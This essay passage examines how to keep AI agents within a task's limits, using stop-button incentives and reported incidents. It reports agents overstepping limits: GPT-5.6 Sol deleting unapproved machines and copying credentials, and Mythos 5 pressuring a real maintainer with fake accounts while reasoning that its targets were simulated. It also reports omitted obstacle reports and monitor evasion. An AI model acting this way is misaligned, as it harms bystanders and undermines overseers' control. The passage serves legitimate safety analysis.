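Users could also accept that the AI will sometimes go wrong and make sure that they can stop it. Switching off the AI isn't enough if it has already built nanomachines that will carry on without it, so Yudkowsky wants an off switch that stops them too. He suggests defining an abortable plan as one that the AI can, at any time, convert relatively quickly into a low-impact plan.

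Some ways of making strawberries would meet this standard better than others. Tissue in a sealed tank dies if the pumps stop, but microbes in the soil keep multiplying whatever happens in the laboratory, so a plan stops being abortable once it releases them. The definition rules out such a plan before the AI starts, which is more useful than discovering the problem after someone has tried to abort it.

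However, what counts as a safe ending under this definition depends on the impact measure. If freezing everything scores well on that measure, pressing the button could freeze everything.

The AI also needs suitable incentives regarding the button. If it expects a score of 0.9 when nobody interferes, scoring an aborted task 0 gives it a reason to keep people away from the button, while scoring it 1 gives it a reason to frighten its users into pressing it. Designers could set the score for an aborted task to whatever the AI would otherwise have expected, so that it gains nothing either way. It would then have no reason to block the button, but also no reason to repair it if it broke.

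Yudkowsky adds a more ordinary precaution. The AI shouldn't seek more resources than the job needs, and should ask before acquiring new ones or developing a new technology. This is the easiest of these ideas to observe in current AI systems, which often have to decide whether to ask or go ahead.

### The wrong three machines

Companies now use language models as agents, which carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. Many of these jobs have a limited scope, such as fixing a particular fault or deleting certain files. The people who assign the jobs set limits in ordinary language, and developers train the models to respect them. The agents' mistakes therefore give some evidence about getting an AI to do a task "and nothing else", though their tasks are much easier than making the strawberries.

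OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own offices. A user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent couldn't find their names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone, and stopped when the user objected.

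The instruction was clear: the user had named the machines, and the agent knew that the ones it deleted had different names. But nobody had forbidden it to touch the others. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to both overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. A conservative agent would treat only the three named machines as approved, and ask the user when it couldn't find them.

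In another case, a user had asked Sol to keep work running, but a job failed because it couldn't read its files. Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job, none of which the user had authorised. Here Sol did complete what the user had asked for, but went too far in how it did so.

To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI took the opening parts of real coding sessions and had Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue them with simulated tools. An automated monitor graded the behaviour. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. OpenAI says the absolute rates were low and suspects that Sol's greater persistence partly explains the difference between the models. The behaviour could be more pronounced when the model's standing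 instructions called for persistence. This is roughly what one would expect if trying harder makes side effects more likely, though OpenAI didn't isolate persistence as the cause.

The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%.

OpenAI also tests for side effects directly, by placing a user's own changes among the files an agent has to work on and measuring whether the agent can finish without overwriting them. Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving the changes alone, and equally well on a combined measure that also required it to complete the task. So a model can do about as well as another at avoiding one familiar kind of damage while doing more damage of other kinds. An impact measure is supposed to help with this because it doesn't need a separate test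 for each kind.

In the best-known case outside the laboratories, the agent did something the user had forbidden. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Hyrax's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Deleting Production Data* (2026), a company blog post and so a weaker source, reports that Sol wiped a live database and nearly emptied a developer's home folder without asking for confirmation. These reports show that such failures happen but not how common they are, because people rarely write about agents that leave a database alone.

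### A security test that reached real people

A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* says the tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the worst of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who ran the project. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

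AISI's own mistakes contributed. According to the news site Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the agents towards more transgressive ideas. AISI also hadn't realised that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive people. This is different from a case where an agent ignores a direct order.

Mythos 5 had also described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. If this was merely a mistake, better information would fix it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI. On long jobs, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real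 person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so it couldn't reach anyone. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions of information, most of Mythos 5's answers stated that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but even after all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. This last figure may slightly overstate the problem, because a user would normally put such an order in the instructions, not in a summary of earlier work.

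Six of the seven models the researchers tested this way showed the same gap between their answers and their behavior. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

The models wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Of the runs that ended in an attack, between 11% and 57%, depending on the model, contained any explicit thought about harming real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues drew up 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect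 that training which rewards finished tasks causes it, but they had too little information about the training to be sure.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which people had given Claude false information. According to the test's instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The AISI replays contained no such false instruction. The two sets of cases are not entirely distinct, because Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic also found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

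### The same score for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. In each one, the summary of earlier work described failed attempts on an authorised target, and the model could attack outsiders instead. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
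|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted the attack would fail. The strawberry task is meant to be too hard for an AI to pass this way. Järviniemi and colleagues think greater ability may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra.

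Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but their output was also much more likely to include the suspicion that someone was testing their alignment, which appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. The experiment doesn't show whether the newer models learned to respect limits or to recognise this sort of test.

By contrast, GPT-6 Astra correctly labeled its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Its attacks were out of bounds even within the simulation, though one could argue that it would never attack a real person. However, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quotes AISI's reminder that models from other companies had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before acting against real targets.

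OpenAI's own results for Astra look far better. Its engineers tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and Astra 0%. In AISI's scenarios, though, Astra exceeded its limits more often than Sol did. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things, but a zero on one clearly doesn't carry over to the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a smaller difference in a broader comparison, a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra was also significantly less likely to take destructive steps, such as losing data or making unauthorised purchases, in realistic browsing and office settings. A week after publication,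 OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the next generation had improved again, with fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent reduce these omissions substantially. Such an omission does no damage by itself, but people who don't hear about an obstacle, like the missing item that began the case of the virtual machines, can't decide whether the agent should work around it.

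### During the job and after it

These failures all happened while the agent was still trying to finish its task. Sol deleted the wrong machines because it couldn't find the right ones, and Mythos 5 turned to outsiders when it made no progress with its authorised target. Making identical strawberries would present such obstacles for years, so an AI with the same habits would have many chances to take a laboratory, a password or a person's cooperation without permission. This part of Yudkowsky's worry no longer depends on imagining a superintelligence, because existing AIs have already behaved this way.

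The cases offer much less support for the other part, which concerns what an AI does after it has put the strawberries on the plate. None of these agents guarded its finished work, kept checking it endlessly or resisted being shut down. Sol stopped when its user complained. OpenAI's monitor has a more severe grade for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and the company had not observed Sol doing anything at that level. An agent whose job ends when the test accepts its answer also has little opportunity to show whether it would take extreme measures to protect that answer.

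The replays also don't show whether an AI has a lasting goal that conflicts with its users' wishes. A trained habit of finishing tasks would explain most of what Mythos 5 did. Such a habit may be easier to correct than the hidden aims Soares fears, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's later models give some reason for hope. But the replays are evidence against the reassuring idea that an AI will respect a limit once it understands what the limit is for, since Mythos 5 could explain who would be hurt when asked directly.

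For now, developers rely heavily on watching their agents. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's internal work that involves tools, and the system alerts people who can stop a job. This is a simple stop button with the weakness Yudkowsky described, since stopping an agent doesn't restore the files it has deleted or recall the messages it has sent. It also depends on noticing trouble in time. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. For a job like the strawberries, users would need to know before each step whether they could still reverse it, and they can't learn this from a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning unless the agent has worked it out.
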